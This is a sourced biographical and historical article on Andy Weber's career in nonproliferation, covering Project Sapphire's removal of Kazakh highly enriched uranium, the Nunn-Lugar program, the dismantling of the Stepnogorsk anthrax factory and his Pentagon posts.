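# Andy Weber's career, from removing Soviet weapons to the Council on Strategic Risks

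## Who Andy Weber is and the program that shaped his career

Andrew C. "Andy" Weber (born 1960) is a former American diplomat and defense official who has worked since the early 1990s on reducing nuclear, chemical and biological threats. He came to the subject more or less by accident when, as a young diplomat in newly independent Kazakhstan, he followed up a tip about uranium for sale. He then helped the US government fly about 600 kilograms of it to the United States in an operation called Project Sapphire. He later oversaw the Pentagon's nuclear, chemical and biological defense programs, and he is now a senior fellow at the Council on Strategic Risks, a nonprofit security policy institute in Washington.

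| Date | Degree or post |
|---|---|
| 1982 | Bachelor's degree, Cornell University |
| 1986 | Master of Science in Foreign Service, Georgetown University |
| Until 1996 | US Foreign Service: Saudi Arabia, Germany, Kazakhstan, Hong Kong |
| December 1996 to May 2009 | Adviser for threat reduction policy, Office of the Secretary of Defense |
| May 2009 to October 2014 | Assistant secretary of defense for nuclear, chemical and biological defense programs |
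| From October 2014 | Deputy coordinator for Ebola response, State Department |
| 2016 to 2017 | Senior fellow, Belfer Center, Harvard Kennedy School |
| By 2019 | Senior fellow, Council on Strategic Risks |

Weber's Foreign Service years are the least clear part of his career. When President Obama nominated him in 2009, Inside Defense printed the White House biography, which lists the four postings in that order but gives no dates. The later biographies from the Belfer Center and the Hertz Foundation's *Hon. Andy Weber* give the same undated list. Only the Kazakhstan posting can be dated from another source. An article by the journalist David Hoffman, reposted as neweurasia's *Half a Ton of Uranium*, says Weber started at the embassy in Almaty "just months" before December 1993. He was still there for the uranium airlift in November 1994. If the list is chronological, he served in Hong Kong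 at some point between that airlift and December 1996, when he moved to the Pentagon according to both the Strauss Center's *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2022) and the Toda Peace Institute's *Andrew Weber*. None of these biographies gives dates for Saudi Arabia or Germany.

In Almaty, Weber was a 33-year-old first secretary, a mid-level diplomatic rank. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes him as chief of the embassy's political-military section.

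### What Washington feared after 1991

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, its nuclear weapons were in four new states: Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Kazakhstan alone had 1,410 warheads, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Lugar highlights US Kazakhstan Nunn Lugar cooperation*. In Wiblin and Harris's podcast interview *Andy Weber on rendering bioweapons obsolete* (2021), Weber said that American officials' main worry shifted from a Soviet attack to Soviet weakness. A government that could not pay its guards might lose control of the weapons, the materials used to make them, or the scientists who knew how to build them. Weber named North Korea and Iran as the potential buyers.

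Declassified records support him on the main point. The National Security Archive (2014), a research institute at George Washington University that gets government documents released, published a July 1994 cable from the US embassy in Moscow. It reported that workers at Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70, the two Soviet laboratories that designed nuclear weapons, had gone three months without pay. The diplomats wrote that this made thefts more likely, not certain. After a trip to the region in November 1992, Senator Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat, had described scientists who could build weapons of mass destruction and missiles and "who also have a very difficult time taking care of their families."

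No one in Washington knew how much nuclear material there was. In the summer of 1993 Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, disclosed that his country had accumulated up to 1,200 metric tons of highly enriched uranium, much more than US analysts had thought.

How real was the market? In January 1992 two Russian officials told the Moscow embassy that press reports of nuclear smuggling were unreliable, and Weber's own memories partly support them. In Statecraft's *How to secure weapons grade uranium*, an interview about his years in Kazakhstan, he recalled sellers who offered samples of less than a gram and promised that much more lay behind them. Most such stories did not check out. But US intelligence could watch the swindlers pitch to Libya and Iran, because the swindlers knew that those governments wanted to buy. So the market was largely fraudulent on the selling side and apparently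 quite serious on the buying side, which meant that a genuine offer would be easy to dismiss and dangerous to miss. One physical trace of Iranian interest turned up later. RFE/RL's *Project Sapphire* reports that the Kazakh factory where the uranium lay also held crates of beryllium, a metal with nuclear uses, addressed to Tehran. (That is evidence that somebody in Iran was doing business with the factory. It is not evidence that Iran knew about the uranium.)

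### Why highly enriched uranium matters

Natural uranium is more than 99% uranium-238, which cannot serve as the explosive core of a bomb. About 0.7% is uranium-235, the isotope used in weapons, and enrichment means raising that share. Uranium is considered highly enriched at 20% uranium-235 or more, and weapons-grade at about 90%.

Enriching uranium to weapons grade takes a large industrial plant and is usually the hardest and most visible part of building a bomb. A country that buys the finished material skips that step. Weber told Wiblin and Harris that this was the fear about Iran. Washington was watching for an Iranian enrichment capability, he said, but a purchase in Kazakhstan would have given Iran enough material for "several dozen bombs right away" without one.

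"Several dozen" is at the high end. Hoffman's article gives about 24 bombs, or 25 kilograms each, and the National Security Archive (2015) gives 20. "Right away" also needs qualifying, because the 600 kilograms were not all in the same form. Jeff Starr, a Pentagon official who worked on the removal, says in the Manassas Journal Messenger's *U.S. team assesses unsafe fuel from ex-Soviet country* that about 200 kilograms were nearly pure weapons-grade metal, usable with almost no processing. That is enough for eight bombs at Hoffman's rate. Even eight bombs' worth was alarming at the time. Tirpak's *Project Sapphire* recalls the CIA's alarm that North Korea might have enough material for two or three.

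### The Soviet biological weapons program

Biological weapons spread disease on purpose. President Nixon ended the American program in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons, came into force in 1975. The Soviet Union joined the treaty, but the convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet government used this to hide its own weapons program. By Weber's account, Moscow raised its spending just as the treaty took effect, reasoning that it could gain an advantage now that the Americans had stopped. The program went on developing and producing weapons for well over a decade, in breach of the treaty's central ban.

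Weber says that the program at its height had 50 or 60 facilities and 40,000 or 50,000 scientists and engineers. He gave these round numbers from memory, without a year or a breakdown by ministry. The headcount also depends on whether it includes everyone at a civilian institute that had one secret laboratory. The figures are best taken as an insider's estimate of the order of magnitude.

The West learned the scale of the Soviet program from Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist in it who defected in 1989. A 2010 Foreign Service Journal review of Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* calls Pasechnik's defection the key breakthrough and adds that the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, shut the program down the next year. But Weber says the program ran until the Soviet collapse, and he said in 2021 that he was concerned Russia still kept parts of it going on a much smaller scale. Both accounts of 1990 may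 be right, because a secret program's dozens of sites may not close until years after the order to close them.

Uranium could be weighed, locked up and flown out, but the biological program was harder to contain because much of its danger lay in what its staff knew. Even if the true number of staff was only half of Weber's figure, there were far too many to resettle abroad. Weber says the United States and Europe did help some weapons scientists emigrate, but the main strategy was to pay them to do peaceful work where they already lived.

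### The Nunn-Lugar law and how a project ran

The money for this came from a law that Nunn and Senator Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican, wrote in 1991. The law created what became the Cooperative Threat Reduction program, usually called the Nunn-Lugar program, and put the Pentagon in charge. The US defense budget would now pay to guard and dismantle the arsenal that the Pentagon had spent four decades preparing to face. Weber remembers the Pentagon as "a little reluctant" at first to work on this with Russia.

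By law, a country could receive aid only if the US president certified that it had committed itself to certain goals, including disarmament. The two governments then signed an umbrella agreement, followed by narrower agreements under it for particular jobs. The papers on Kazakhstan that the National Security Archive gathered for a 2015 conference show this sequence: work on the certification in May and June 1992, cables about an umbrella agreement by November, and by 1996 an amendment to an agreement between the Pentagon and the Kazakh science ministry on eliminating nuclear weapons infrastructure. The process was slow. General William Burns, who led the American delegation on dismantlement, told the Senate in February 1993 that Kazakhstan had been early and enthusiastic in ratifying START, the treaty cutting long-range nuclear weapons, but had signed no specific agreement on dismantlement.

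The receiving governments bargained. When Nunn and Lugar visited Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, in November 1992, Nazarbayev asked what share of the money his country could expect. Lugar told him that $100 million to $200 million would be available for destroying silos and missiles. Nazarbayev also wanted Kazakh experts, and not only Russians, to get technical training in the United States.

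In Russia, the program followed requests from Moscow, which was suddenly moving large numbers of warheads around the country and was worried about accidents and attacks, according to CISAC, Stanford's center for international security. The Pentagon managed the projects with support from the US national nuclear laboratories. Together they supplied accident-resistant containers, armored blankets to stop bullets, and rail cars that allowed secure monitoring of the shipments, and they helped build a storage facility for nuclear material at Mayak. Elsewhere, the Pentagon hired former weapons workers. In Kazakhstan, the people who had built an anthrax factory dismantled it under direct contract with the US Defense Department.

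### Why it worked, and how well

Weber's explanation is that the program let Americans deal with the weapons' custodians. He told Wiblin and Harris that there were some talks with foreign ministries, but most of the work happened at remote sites, with the engineers and security forces who guarded the weapons and felt responsible for them. They were desperate for money and curious about Americans, whom most of them had never met.

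His best example is Vector, a virology institute in Siberia that had worked on biological weapons. Sensitive intercepts showed that Iran was courting its scientists. The usual response would have been a formal protest to Moscow. Weber and his colleagues instead went to the director, Lev Sandakhchiev, who mostly cared about paying his staff, and offered him joint research and better security if he cut ties with the Iranians. He agreed, in return for about $3 million in assistance, even though this went against his own government's policy. Weber says US intelligence then confirmed that the ties had ended. This is stronger evidence than the general claim of success, because Iran's interest was known and there was a way to check that the contact had stopped.

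The general claim is harder to assess, because a decade without a known disaster could mean either that the program stopped sales or that there were few sales to stop. Wiblin asked whether some material might have leaked out unnoticed, or whether fewer people wanted to buy it than Washington had supposed. Weber answered that nobody gets credit for a catastrophe that did not happen, then gave reasons for the program's success. His complaint about prevention work is fair, but it does not answer Wiblin's question.

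A second difficulty appears in Weber's Statecraft interview. After he and colleagues briefed a commission on weapons of mass destruction about Vector, one member asked why this program worked when so many others did not. Dave McCurdy, a former congressman from Oklahoma, answered that it depended on entrepreneurs inside government, "almost in spite of this system," and so could not be institutionalized or scaled up. Weber thinks he was right. If so, the method depends on having people like Weber in the right posts.

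The Nunn-Lugar program also depended on national governments more than the talk of custodians suggests. Removing every warhead from Kazakhstan by 1995 took close cooperation from the Russian military, as the National Security Archive notes. Ukraine seriously considered keeping its weapons and gave them up after negotiations between governments. The work at Vector was possible because Moscow was weak. Russia pulled out of the Nunn-Lugar programs in 2013, once it was strong enough to refuse.

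The totals are nonetheless large. Besides the 1,410 warheads, Weber counts a Russian chemical arsenal of 40,000 tons that the United States helped to destroy under international supervision. At Semipalatinsk, the old Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan, scavengers were digging for scrap metal near an estimated 440 pounds of abandoned plutonium. Securing it took 17 years and $150 million, according to Knight Science Journalism. The price was low for securing enough material for a dozen or more bombs, but 17 years was a very long time to leave it at risk.

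The biggest cut in highly enriched uranium came from outside Nunn-Lugar, through a commercial deal in which Russia agreed to turn about a million pounds of it into fuel for American power plants. By the figures in the Los Angeles Times' *A race with the terrorists*, that is nearly 800 times what Project Sapphire removed. The same article reports that a dedicated US initiative for civilian nuclear material began only in the mid-2000s.

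The National Academy of Sciences, an independent adviser to the US government, reviewed the program's future in a report that Weber discussed at his confirmation hearing in May 2009. *Nominee Plans to Draw on Lessons From Past Threat Reduction Programs* (Quigley, 2009) gives two of the report's recommendations, which were to extend the program's approach beyond the former Soviet Union and to run it with less bureaucracy and more flexibility. The first suggests that the Academy thought the program had worked. Weber, who had worked in that bureaucracy for more than twelve years, told the senators that he endorsed every recommendation in the report.

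## Kazakhstan: the uranium and the anthrax factory

### The tip and the note

The uranium was at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk, a formerly closed industrial city in northeastern Kazakhstan. The plant made almost half the fuel pellets for Soviet-type power reactors, and it had also made fuel for the secret Alfa class of nuclear submarines. When Moscow dropped the submarine work, some highly enriched uranium was left at the plant. By 1993, Russian orders had dried up and the plant's employees had gone months without pay, according to Togzhan Kassenova's *Project Sapphire* (2022).

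Weber traces the affair to his car mechanic, a fixer named Slava, who asked him whether he wanted to buy some uranium. Other accounts start with Vitaly Mette, Ulba's director and a former submarine officer. According to Hoffman, Mette left a message for Weber with the mechanic in the summer of 1993, so Slava was probably passing on Mette's offer.

It is harder to tell whether Mette was acting for himself or for his government. Weber says the offer felt like a black market deal, which he then worked to move into a secret channel between governments. Kassenova writes that Kazakhstan's leaders had already decided to offer the uranium to the United States and deliberately made the offer informally, through Mette. They had reason to hurry because Kazakhstan was about to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and open its plants to international inspectors. Nothing declassified so far shows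 who authorized Mette. But he became deputy prime minister in October 1994, which seems unlikely if he had tried to sell the state's uranium for himself. Kassenova's version is therefore more likely, though Weber may not have known it at the time.

Janet Bogue, who headed the embassy's political section from 1994, gave a third version in an oral history that Allegar edited. She said Kazakhstan's science minister told one of her colleagues about the uranium on a ski trip. Bogue reached Almaty after the first reports had gone to Washington, so her account is weak evidence of how the matter began, but the minister may well have been a second source.

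That autumn, Weber tried to get a straight answer from Mette about the plant's uranium. The two went hunting in the Altai Mountains, with a good deal of vodka and a naked steam bath, and Weber shot a moose. Mette then had him driven around the plant, but dodged the question when Weber asked whether it held any highly enriched uranium. Weber told him that Washington would not take the offer seriously without an amount and an enrichment level. In December 1993, a former KGB border guard, Colonel Korbator, took Weber for a walk in a snowy courtyard in Almaty and handed him a slip of paper that read "U235; 90 percent; 600 kilos."

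### From disbelief to a decision

US intelligence had no sign of weapons-grade material at Ulba, which it knew as a maker of low-enriched fuel. Weber told Statecraft that he believed the note at once because he trusted Mette. His trust was weak evidence for so large a claim, and swindlers were common, so the skeptics in Washington had reason to doubt it. The State Department urgently asked for more detail, but then nothing happened for about a month, which is harder to excuse than the skepticism. Kassenova suggests that officials were preoccupied with Ukraine and North Korea and had no template for such a case.

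In January 1994 Weber's cable came up as an afterthought at a White House meeting. Ashton Carter, an assistant secretary of defense, volunteered to take charge. He told Jeff Starr to put together a team and get the uranium out, if possible within a month. Starr's "tiger team" had two members each from the CIA, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the State Department and several other agencies. It also gave parts of the analysis to government experts without telling them what the work was for.

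Weber needed President Nazarbayev's permission to check the note. Nazarbayev came to Washington on 14 February 1994 to meet President Clinton. At a White House (1994) briefing, officials said that he had brought the papers for joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that US economic aid would rise from about $91 million to $226 million. Weber and the US ambassador, William Courtney, met him privately in his bedroom at Blair House, the government's guest house across the street from the White House, and asked him to let Weber and a technical expert visit Ulba. Nazarbayev agreed, insisted on secrecy and told the head of his security service to arrange the visit.

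The expert was Elwood Gift, an engineer from Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the Y-12 plant stores much of America's own highly enriched uranium. The Manassas Journal Messenger puts his trip in February. A declassified document settles the point: Gift (1994), in *Analysis of HEU Samples from the Ulba Metallurgical Plant*, dates the sampling to early March. (Hoffman has him landing in Kazakhstan on 1 March and waiting out a snowstorm at Weber's house, so he may have left home in February.)

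Weber and Gift flew north under false names. At the storeroom they found one guard with a pistol, and a padlock that Weber compares to something from the Civil War. Inside, steel buckets of uranium stood well apart on plywood, because too much uranium in one place can start a chain reaction. When a technician filed shavings off a metal rod, it threw sparks, which worried Weber more than it worried Gift. They left with eight solid samples and three solutions, containing less than 15 grams of uranium in all. At Y-12 the samples averaged 89.62% uranium-235, confirming what the note had said about the enrichment.

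Courtney's cable about the visit, which mentioned the padlock, finally alarmed Washington. Starr's team first considered leaving the uranium in place and paying for better security. Accounts differ on why they rejected this. The Manassas Journal Messenger calls it the "cheap option" and cites Kazakhstan's uncertain political future, while Tirpak, who also spoke to Starr, writes that the security would have cost too much to build and maintain. These could both be true if the security was cheap for the first year but expensive over the following decades. Starr's better argument was that Washington could never have been sure the guards were doing their job.

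According to Weber, the Energy Department was the main opponent of bringing the uranium to America. It argued that paying for the uranium would create a market. Weber replied that if people were selling such material, he wanted them to come to the United States first. That is a good answer for uranium already on offer, but a weaker one for material that might be sold later, since a known buyer gives other people a reason to steal.

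Some officials wanted Russia to take the uranium back, but Russia did not want it. A junior official at the atomic energy ministry in Moscow asked only for a cut of the proceeds. Vice President Gore then sent the Russian prime minister a letter worded to inform him without asking permission. Nazarbayev phoned President Yeltsin, who promised not to interfere.

The rest of the delay had domestic causes. Pentagon lawyers had to work out whether Nunn-Lugar money could be used to buy uranium, the law required a public environmental assessment of a secret project, and Tennessee was in the middle of an election campaign. Laura Holgate, who worked for Carter at the time, later said, "The U.S. government ought to be ashamed of itself." Clinton signed the order on 7 October 1994, ten months after the note. Weber had pressed for speed from Almaty, but Carter and Starr did most of the work to get a decision.

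### How much there was, and how usable

Sources give the quantity as 581 kilograms or about 600. These agree within rounding, and the evidence supports nothing more exact than "about 600", because the declassified papers don't clearly distinguish total uranium from uranium-235. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Project Sapphire After Action Report*, which the agency later declassified, gives roughly 600 kilograms of uranium-235. In the US Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (1994), Defense Secretary William Perry spoke of about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, only nine-tenths of which would be uranium-235. Laumulin (1995), in *Political Aspects of Kazakhstan's Nuclear Policies*, gives 558 kilograms of uranium-235. At Gift's enrichment level, that would mean about 620 kilograms of uranium, which is inconsistent with 581.

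Russia's atomic energy ministry insisted that there could have been only about 194 kilograms of uranium, but the Americans weighed it and found more. Laumulin, a former Kazakh foreign ministry official, thinks Moscow was trying to save face.

A more serious argument was over how much of the uranium a thief could have used. The material weighed about 2,200 kilograms in total, because most of the uranium was mixed with toxic beryllium. Some of Gift's samples were less than a tenth uranium by weight. Kazakh experts held that only about 5% of the highly enriched uranium was pure enough for weapons, according to *Ulba Metallurgical Plant*, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington nonprofit. That would be about 30 kilograms, roughly enough for one bomb. Starr put the amount of nearly pure metal at 200 kilograms. The difference matters less because, as Spurgeon Keeny of the Arms Control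 Association told Time's *Arms Control*, anyone able to build a bomb could also process the rest.

### Packing and flying

A team of 31 people reached Ust-Kamenogorsk on 9 and 10 October in three C-5s, the Air Force's largest transport planes. Nobody in the airport's control tower spoke English, so Weber talked the pilots down from there. Alex Riedy, an engineer at Oak Ridge, led 25 technicians. The others were a doctor, a communications specialist and four people from the Pentagon's On-Site Inspection Agency, three of them interpreters. Their cover story was that they were helping Kazakhstan meet its obligations to international nuclear inspectors, according to Frontline's *Project Sapphire*.

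From 14 October to 11 November they worked twelve hours a day, six days a week, through 1,032 containers. They opened each one, analyzed the contents in sealed glove boxes, baked out moisture where necessary and repacked the uranium in quart-size cans, which went into 448 foam-lined drums. The beryllium was the hard part because Riedy calculated that too much of it in one package could set off a chain reaction, and the amount varied from one container to the next.

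This was also the first proper check of the uranium at Ulba. Riedy explained in The Moscow Times' *How U.S. Tackled Uranium Transfer* that the plant tracked its uranium by hand in books, without chemical assays or radiation sensors. So a careful thief with access to the books might have gone unnoticed for a long time.

The after-action report praises the technicians' skill and is scathing about nearly everything else. Some of them discussed classified matters in the hotel within earshot of strangers, and gave away details in phone calls home. The report's author thought Riedy too inexperienced to lead a group of that size. A hostile Ulba employee took two Americans into a building where beryllium and uranium were on fire. (They had respirators with them.)

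The team was ready to leave on 16 November, but bad weather, mechanical trouble and outdated forecasts kept the planes in Turkey, and only three of the five C-5s requested for the mission were available. The first landed on 19 November. The convoy set out for the airport at about 3 a.m. over black ice, on a route guarded by Kazakh special forces. Weber rode in the lead car beside the head of security and dreaded having to call Washington to report that a truck had slid into the Irtysh River. At the airport, workers cleared snow from the runway with a jet engine bolted to a truck, and a fire engine came from town because the de-icing equipment could not reach the C-5's tail.

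One plane left on 20 November with half the uranium, and two more followed the next day. RFE/RL dates the departure to 18 November, but the after-action report rules that out. The same report counts three aerial refuelings on the way to Delaware, Weber remembers three or four, and Tirpak, who interviewed the airlift commander, gives five. Because there were three flights, more than one of these counts may be right. The trip took about 20 hours, the longest C-5 flight up to that time. Trucks then took the drums to Y-12, and a contractor later blended the uranium down for power-plant fuel.

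### What it cost

Perry and the secretaries of state and energy announced the operation on 23 November 1994. A New York Times reporter already had the story from a White House official, but had agreed to hold it until the uranium was safe. Perry told the press that the transfer had gone "very smoothly", with no risk to security or health at either end, which is hard to reconcile with the after-action report. With Kazakhstan's ambassador beside him, he also denied that the Kazakhs had guarded the uranium poorly. Tirpak does describe gates, militiamen and dogs at the plant, so the padlock was not the only barrier.

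Perry said the airlift cost about $3 million but would not disclose what Kazakhstan received, and neither government has confirmed a price since. Frontline's estimate is $10 million to $20 million in cash and goods, Laumulin's is $15 million to $30 million, and a Pentagon source told Time about $100 million. Hoffman's figure of about $27 million is probably the best, because he wrote in 2009 with new documents and interviews. Time's source may have been counting other aid. The payment included 102 computers, 20 Nikon cameras and eight pursuit vehicles, according to NTI. Starr says that talks on the aid package began in earnest only once the uranium was in the United States, when Kazakhstan could no longer use it as leverage.

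### Iran and the Ulba plant, then and in 2026

Perry also said that he knew of no country or group trying to get the uranium. Starr later told Tirpak of information suggesting that Iran knew about the plant. The National Interest's *Celebrating the Success of Project Sapphire* says that Iranians had visited Ulba to buy beryllium for their nuclear program and that Kazakhstan turned them down. Time adds that Iran had reportedly bought some low-grade uranium there in 1992.

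The crates addressed to Tehran are weak evidence that Iran was seeking the highly enriched uranium. RFE/RL reports that they held beryllium, NTI describes them as empty, and Courtney said that nobody ever confirmed the contents. This suggests Iranian interest in Ulba's ordinary products. But a customer already visiting the plant might have found out about the uranium, which was reason enough to remove it quickly.

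In 2026 Kazakhstan offered to store Iran's enriched uranium at Ulba as part of a possible peace deal between Tehran and Washington. RFE/RL's *Iran's Uranium Stockpile May Put Kazakhstan At The Center Of A Nuclear Deal* describes the country as a possible third-party custodian. The offer is less strange than it would have been in 1994, because since 2019 Ulba has held a reserve of low-enriched uranium for the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectors, in a storage building that opened in 2017. Before that the plant diluted 2,900 kilograms of reactor fuel enriched to 26%. In late September there was no officially confirmed agreement between the United States and Iran, according to JasAlash.kz's *Иран АҚШ-пен келісімге келу үшін уран байытуды уақытша тоқтатуға дайын* (2026), a Kazakh newspaper report.

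### The anthrax factory at Stepnogorsk

The Soviet Union founded its anthrax factory at Stepnogorsk, in northern Kazakhstan, in 1982. Three years earlier, a military institute in the Russian city of Sverdlovsk had accidentally released anthrax spores, killing people, and the government curtailed the work there. Specialists and equipment then moved from Sverdlovsk to Stepnogorsk, where the specialists had developed the deadliest Soviet anthrax agent by 1988, according to NTI's *Joint Stock Company "Biomedpreparat-Engineering Center"*.

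Weber told Wiblin and Harris that the factory could produce 300 metric tons of anthrax agent in about eight months, for weapons aimed at the United States. NTI and War on the Rocks give the same tonnage over ten months. The factory kept this capacity ready for war but never went into full production.

Weber could enter the Stepnogorsk factory only with Kazakhstan's permission, because he had no treaty inspections to rely on. Quoted in the Astana Times, he describes the dismantling of the factory as part of the cooperation that grew out of Sapphire, the uranium airlift. Kassenova agrees that Kazakh officials were more willing to tell Americans about other dangerous leftovers after the airlift. But NTI dates the first Nunn-Lugar work with the factory to 1994, the same year as the airlift, so the sequence is less clear-cut than these accounts suggest.

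That first effort was meant to save the factory as a business. Kazakhstan had already turned it into a company called Biomedpreparat and given it about $1 million to make civilian products, which turned out too expensive to sell. The US government and American firms then put $5.8 million into a joint venture, which also failed. NTI blames bad management and poor infrastructure. The plant was also poorly suited to making ordinary medicines because of its size, heating bills and huge workforce.

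In March 1996 the two governments began negotiating to dismantle the equipment instead. They signed a contract on 5 December 1996, the month Weber moved to the Pentagon. The factory's former staff did the work for the Pentagon because they knew how to do it safely and needed the wages. Weber says they took great pride in what they had built, but accepted its dismantling once they learned that the program had been illegal and that the United States had no equivalent.

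The work at the anthrax factory was slow. Planning and sampling lasted until May 1998, and dismantling three buildings took until September 2000. In October 2001, an American military team preparing the factory for decommissioning found live anthrax spores in a pipe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Stockpiles Cause Concern*. The Pentagon dismantled two more production buildings in 2006.

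Nobody at Ulba could replace the lost uranium without an enrichment plant, but anthrax is a bacterium, and someone with the right skills can grow more from a tiny sample. Destroying the fermenters was well worth doing because it took away the means of making anthrax by the ton, though the staff still knew how to make it.

So the staff needed other work, and dismantling the plant could provide it only for a while. When they had finished with the main fermentation building, Weber recalls, they asked whether they could take down another one. He tells this as a story about momentum, but it also shows that they were running out of work. Biomedpreparat went on to make disposable syringes and fermentation products, and the Pentagon built a disease-monitoring station in Astana and trained about 450 people in epidemiology, diagnostics and laboratory safety. NTI's figure for the trainees does not show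 how many had worked at Stepnogorsk. Many of the specialists had left when Moscow stopped funding the plant, years before the Pentagon had a contract to offer them.

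## At the Pentagon, 1996 to 2014

### The adviser years

Weber joined the Office of the Secretary of Defense in December 1996 as adviser for threat reduction policy, responsible for Nunn-Lugar projects. He held the job for nearly twelve and a half years, which the Belfer Center rounds up to 13. Much of the work resembled what he had done in Almaty. Someone in a poor, newly independent country had dangerous weapons or materials, Iran was often interested in them, and the United States tried to secure them first.

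When the Soviet Union broke up, Moldova inherited a fleet of MiG-29 fighters. Weber told Wiblin and Harris that these were the Soviet domestic version, wired to carry nuclear weapons, unlike the model that Poland and East Germany flew. Moldova had no need for advanced fighters, Iran was trying to buy them, and the Moldovan government didn't know what else to do with them. In October 1997 the United States bought 21 of the aircraft, 507 air-to-air missiles, and all the spare parts and documentation. It flew everything out in a secret airlift that Weber says lasted nearly three weeks. He says "we negotiated" the deal, so he was one of the negotiators, but that doesn't show how much of it was his doing.

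The aircraft were wired for nuclear weapons but carried none, and Iran had none to put on them. Iran also already flew MiG-29s that it had bought from Moscow. The purchase therefore mainly denied Iran a larger conventional air force, and the wiring would have mattered only if Iran had later built a bomb small enough for the aircraft to carry. Weber openly says that the Americans also wanted to study the technology, which made the aircraft worth buying even if the Iranian deal would have fallen through anyway.

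The Georgian case also involved uranium. A research reactor near Tbilisi held spent fuel and fresh fuel rods of highly enriched uranium. After gunmen attacked the motorcade of Georgia's president, Eduard Shevardnadze, in February 1998, the US government decided that the fuel should be removed. Weber spent about a month in Tbilisi with 50 US Marines and a team from the Energy Department, packing the fuel and arranging a convoy with armored personnel carriers. The fuel went to Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, in April.

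Weber calls this "sort of a mini Project Sapphire". The Georgian fuel came to about 5 kilograms, less than a hundredth of the Kazakh uranium. By Hoffman's figure of 25 kilograms per bomb, that was a fifth of what one bomb needs, so its value to a thief would have depended on finding more elsewhere. Still, removing it took only one flight and a few weeks' work, and it was risky to leave it in a country whose president had just survived an ambush.

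By Weber's account, the biggest obstacle in Georgia was the US State Department, which did not want the Marines to carry weapons. The commander of US forces in Europe insisted that they be armed, and prevailed. Weber doesn't give the State Department's reasons, but they may have been that armed American troops were a novelty in a former Soviet republic and that Moscow was unlikely to welcome them.

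Vector, a virology institute in Siberia, had developed smallpox, Ebola and Marburg virus as weapons, but it had no stock of material that anyone could fly out. According to Weber, the Iranians wanted the viruses and the technology for producing and weaponizing them, and they were inviting Vector's scientists to teach courses in Tehran. Weber instead offered joint research with US and European scientists on vaccines and treatments. Vector's director dropped his Iranian contacts in return for about $3 million in American assistance.

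That approach depended on a director who was willing to let the Americans in. Russia also had three military biological facilities that it never let them enter, including the institute in Sverdlovsk that had released anthrax in 1979. In 2021, Weber was most worried about the sites the program had never reached.

### Vozrozhdeniya Island

Vozrozhdeniya Island, in the Aral Sea, was the Soviet Union's open-air test site for biological weapons and was so secret that Soviet maps did not show it. In 1988 the Soviet military shipped its anthrax stockpile of well over 100 tons there from the Sverdlovsk area, soaked it in bleach and buried it in pits. American scientists who sampled the pits in the 1990s found that some spores were still alive.

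The problem became urgent as the Aral Sea dried up. By 2001 the island had joined the mainland, so people and animals could walk to it. The urgency grew that autumn, when somebody mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists. In October the United States and Uzbekistan, which controlled the part of the island with the pits, agreed on a cleanup. A team from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency and local workers dug up the burial sites and treated the soil with disinfectant in the spring and summer of 2002, for around $5 million.

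Weber's role in the Uzbek cleanup is less clear than his role in Georgia. In his 2022 talk at the Strauss Center, he counted the cleanup among the highlights of his career, and Wiblin and Harris link to a photograph of him on the island. As the Pentagon's adviser on these projects, he was certainly involved, but Brian Hayes, an engineer from the agency, led the work in the field.

The cleanup dealt with what was in the pits, but it could not show whether anyone had taken a sample beforehand.

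Myers (2011), then director of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, told the Senate in *Statement of Mr. Kenneth A. Myers III* that the Nunn-Lugar program had eliminated or converted four former biological weapons production plants and improved security at 19 former weapons and health facilities. Weber puts the total for the Soviet biological program at 50 or 60 facilities. The categories don't match exactly, but the program evidently couldn't reach a good part of the old network.

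### The senior post

President Obama nominated Weber in 2009 as Assistant to the Secretary of Defense for Nuclear and Chemical and Biological Defense Programs. The Senate Armed Services Committee held his hearing on 12 May and then approved him and five other nominees in a single voice vote, Inside Defense reported. The Senate confirmed him on 18 May. His title became Assistant Secretary on 7 January 2011, when Obama signed that year's defense authorization act. Some biographies incorrectly use the later title from 2009.

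The Clinton administration wanted to abolish the office and left it vacant from 1998 to 2001, but Congress insisted on keeping it. By Weber's time it had substantial responsibilities. He advised the defense secretary on nuclear weapons and on chemical and biological defense, and he was staff director of the Nuclear Weapons Council, through which the Pentagon and the Energy Department jointly manage the US nuclear stockpile.

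He also oversaw the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which had about 2,000 staff. Myers reported through Weber to the under secretary for acquisition. In 2010 that was Ashton Carter, who had taken charge of Project Sapphire in 1994. For fiscal year 2012 the agency requested $1.487 billion for itself and handled about $1.5 billion more for the Pentagon's Chemical and Biological Defense Program. Beyond its Nunn-Lugar work, the agency helped develop a 30,000-pound bomb for destroying deeply buried weapons sites, which the United States used against Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025. It also answered more than 1,600 requests a year for technical advice, including some about the Super Bowl.

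Weber's office had programs and budgets but did not control policy, which belonged to a separate branch of the Pentagon. Kenneth Handelman, who represented that branch at a 2011 hearing, remarked that "we don't own a whole lot of money". On policy questions, such as when the United States might use nuclear weapons, Weber was one of several people with a say.

### Beyond the former Soviet Union

At his confirmation hearing, Weber said the National Academy of Sciences' most important recommendation was to take the lessons of Nunn-Lugar to other parts of the world. According to Quigley, Weber named Pakistan and Afghanistan as the first candidates, starting with biological projects, and Southeast Asia and Africa as later possibilities. Weber also cited Defense Secretary Robert Gates, who preferred getting three quarters of a solution within months to waiting years for a complete one.

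In April 2010 the administration asked Congress to raise the agency's budget by 18 percent, its first big increase in twelve years. According to the House Armed Services Committee's *Fiscal Year 2011 National Defense Authorization Act* (2010), a hearing transcript, the request included $59 million more for biological work in the former Soviet Union, Asia and Africa. But Congress failed to pass a full budget, and in March 2011 the agency was still operating on 2010 funding.

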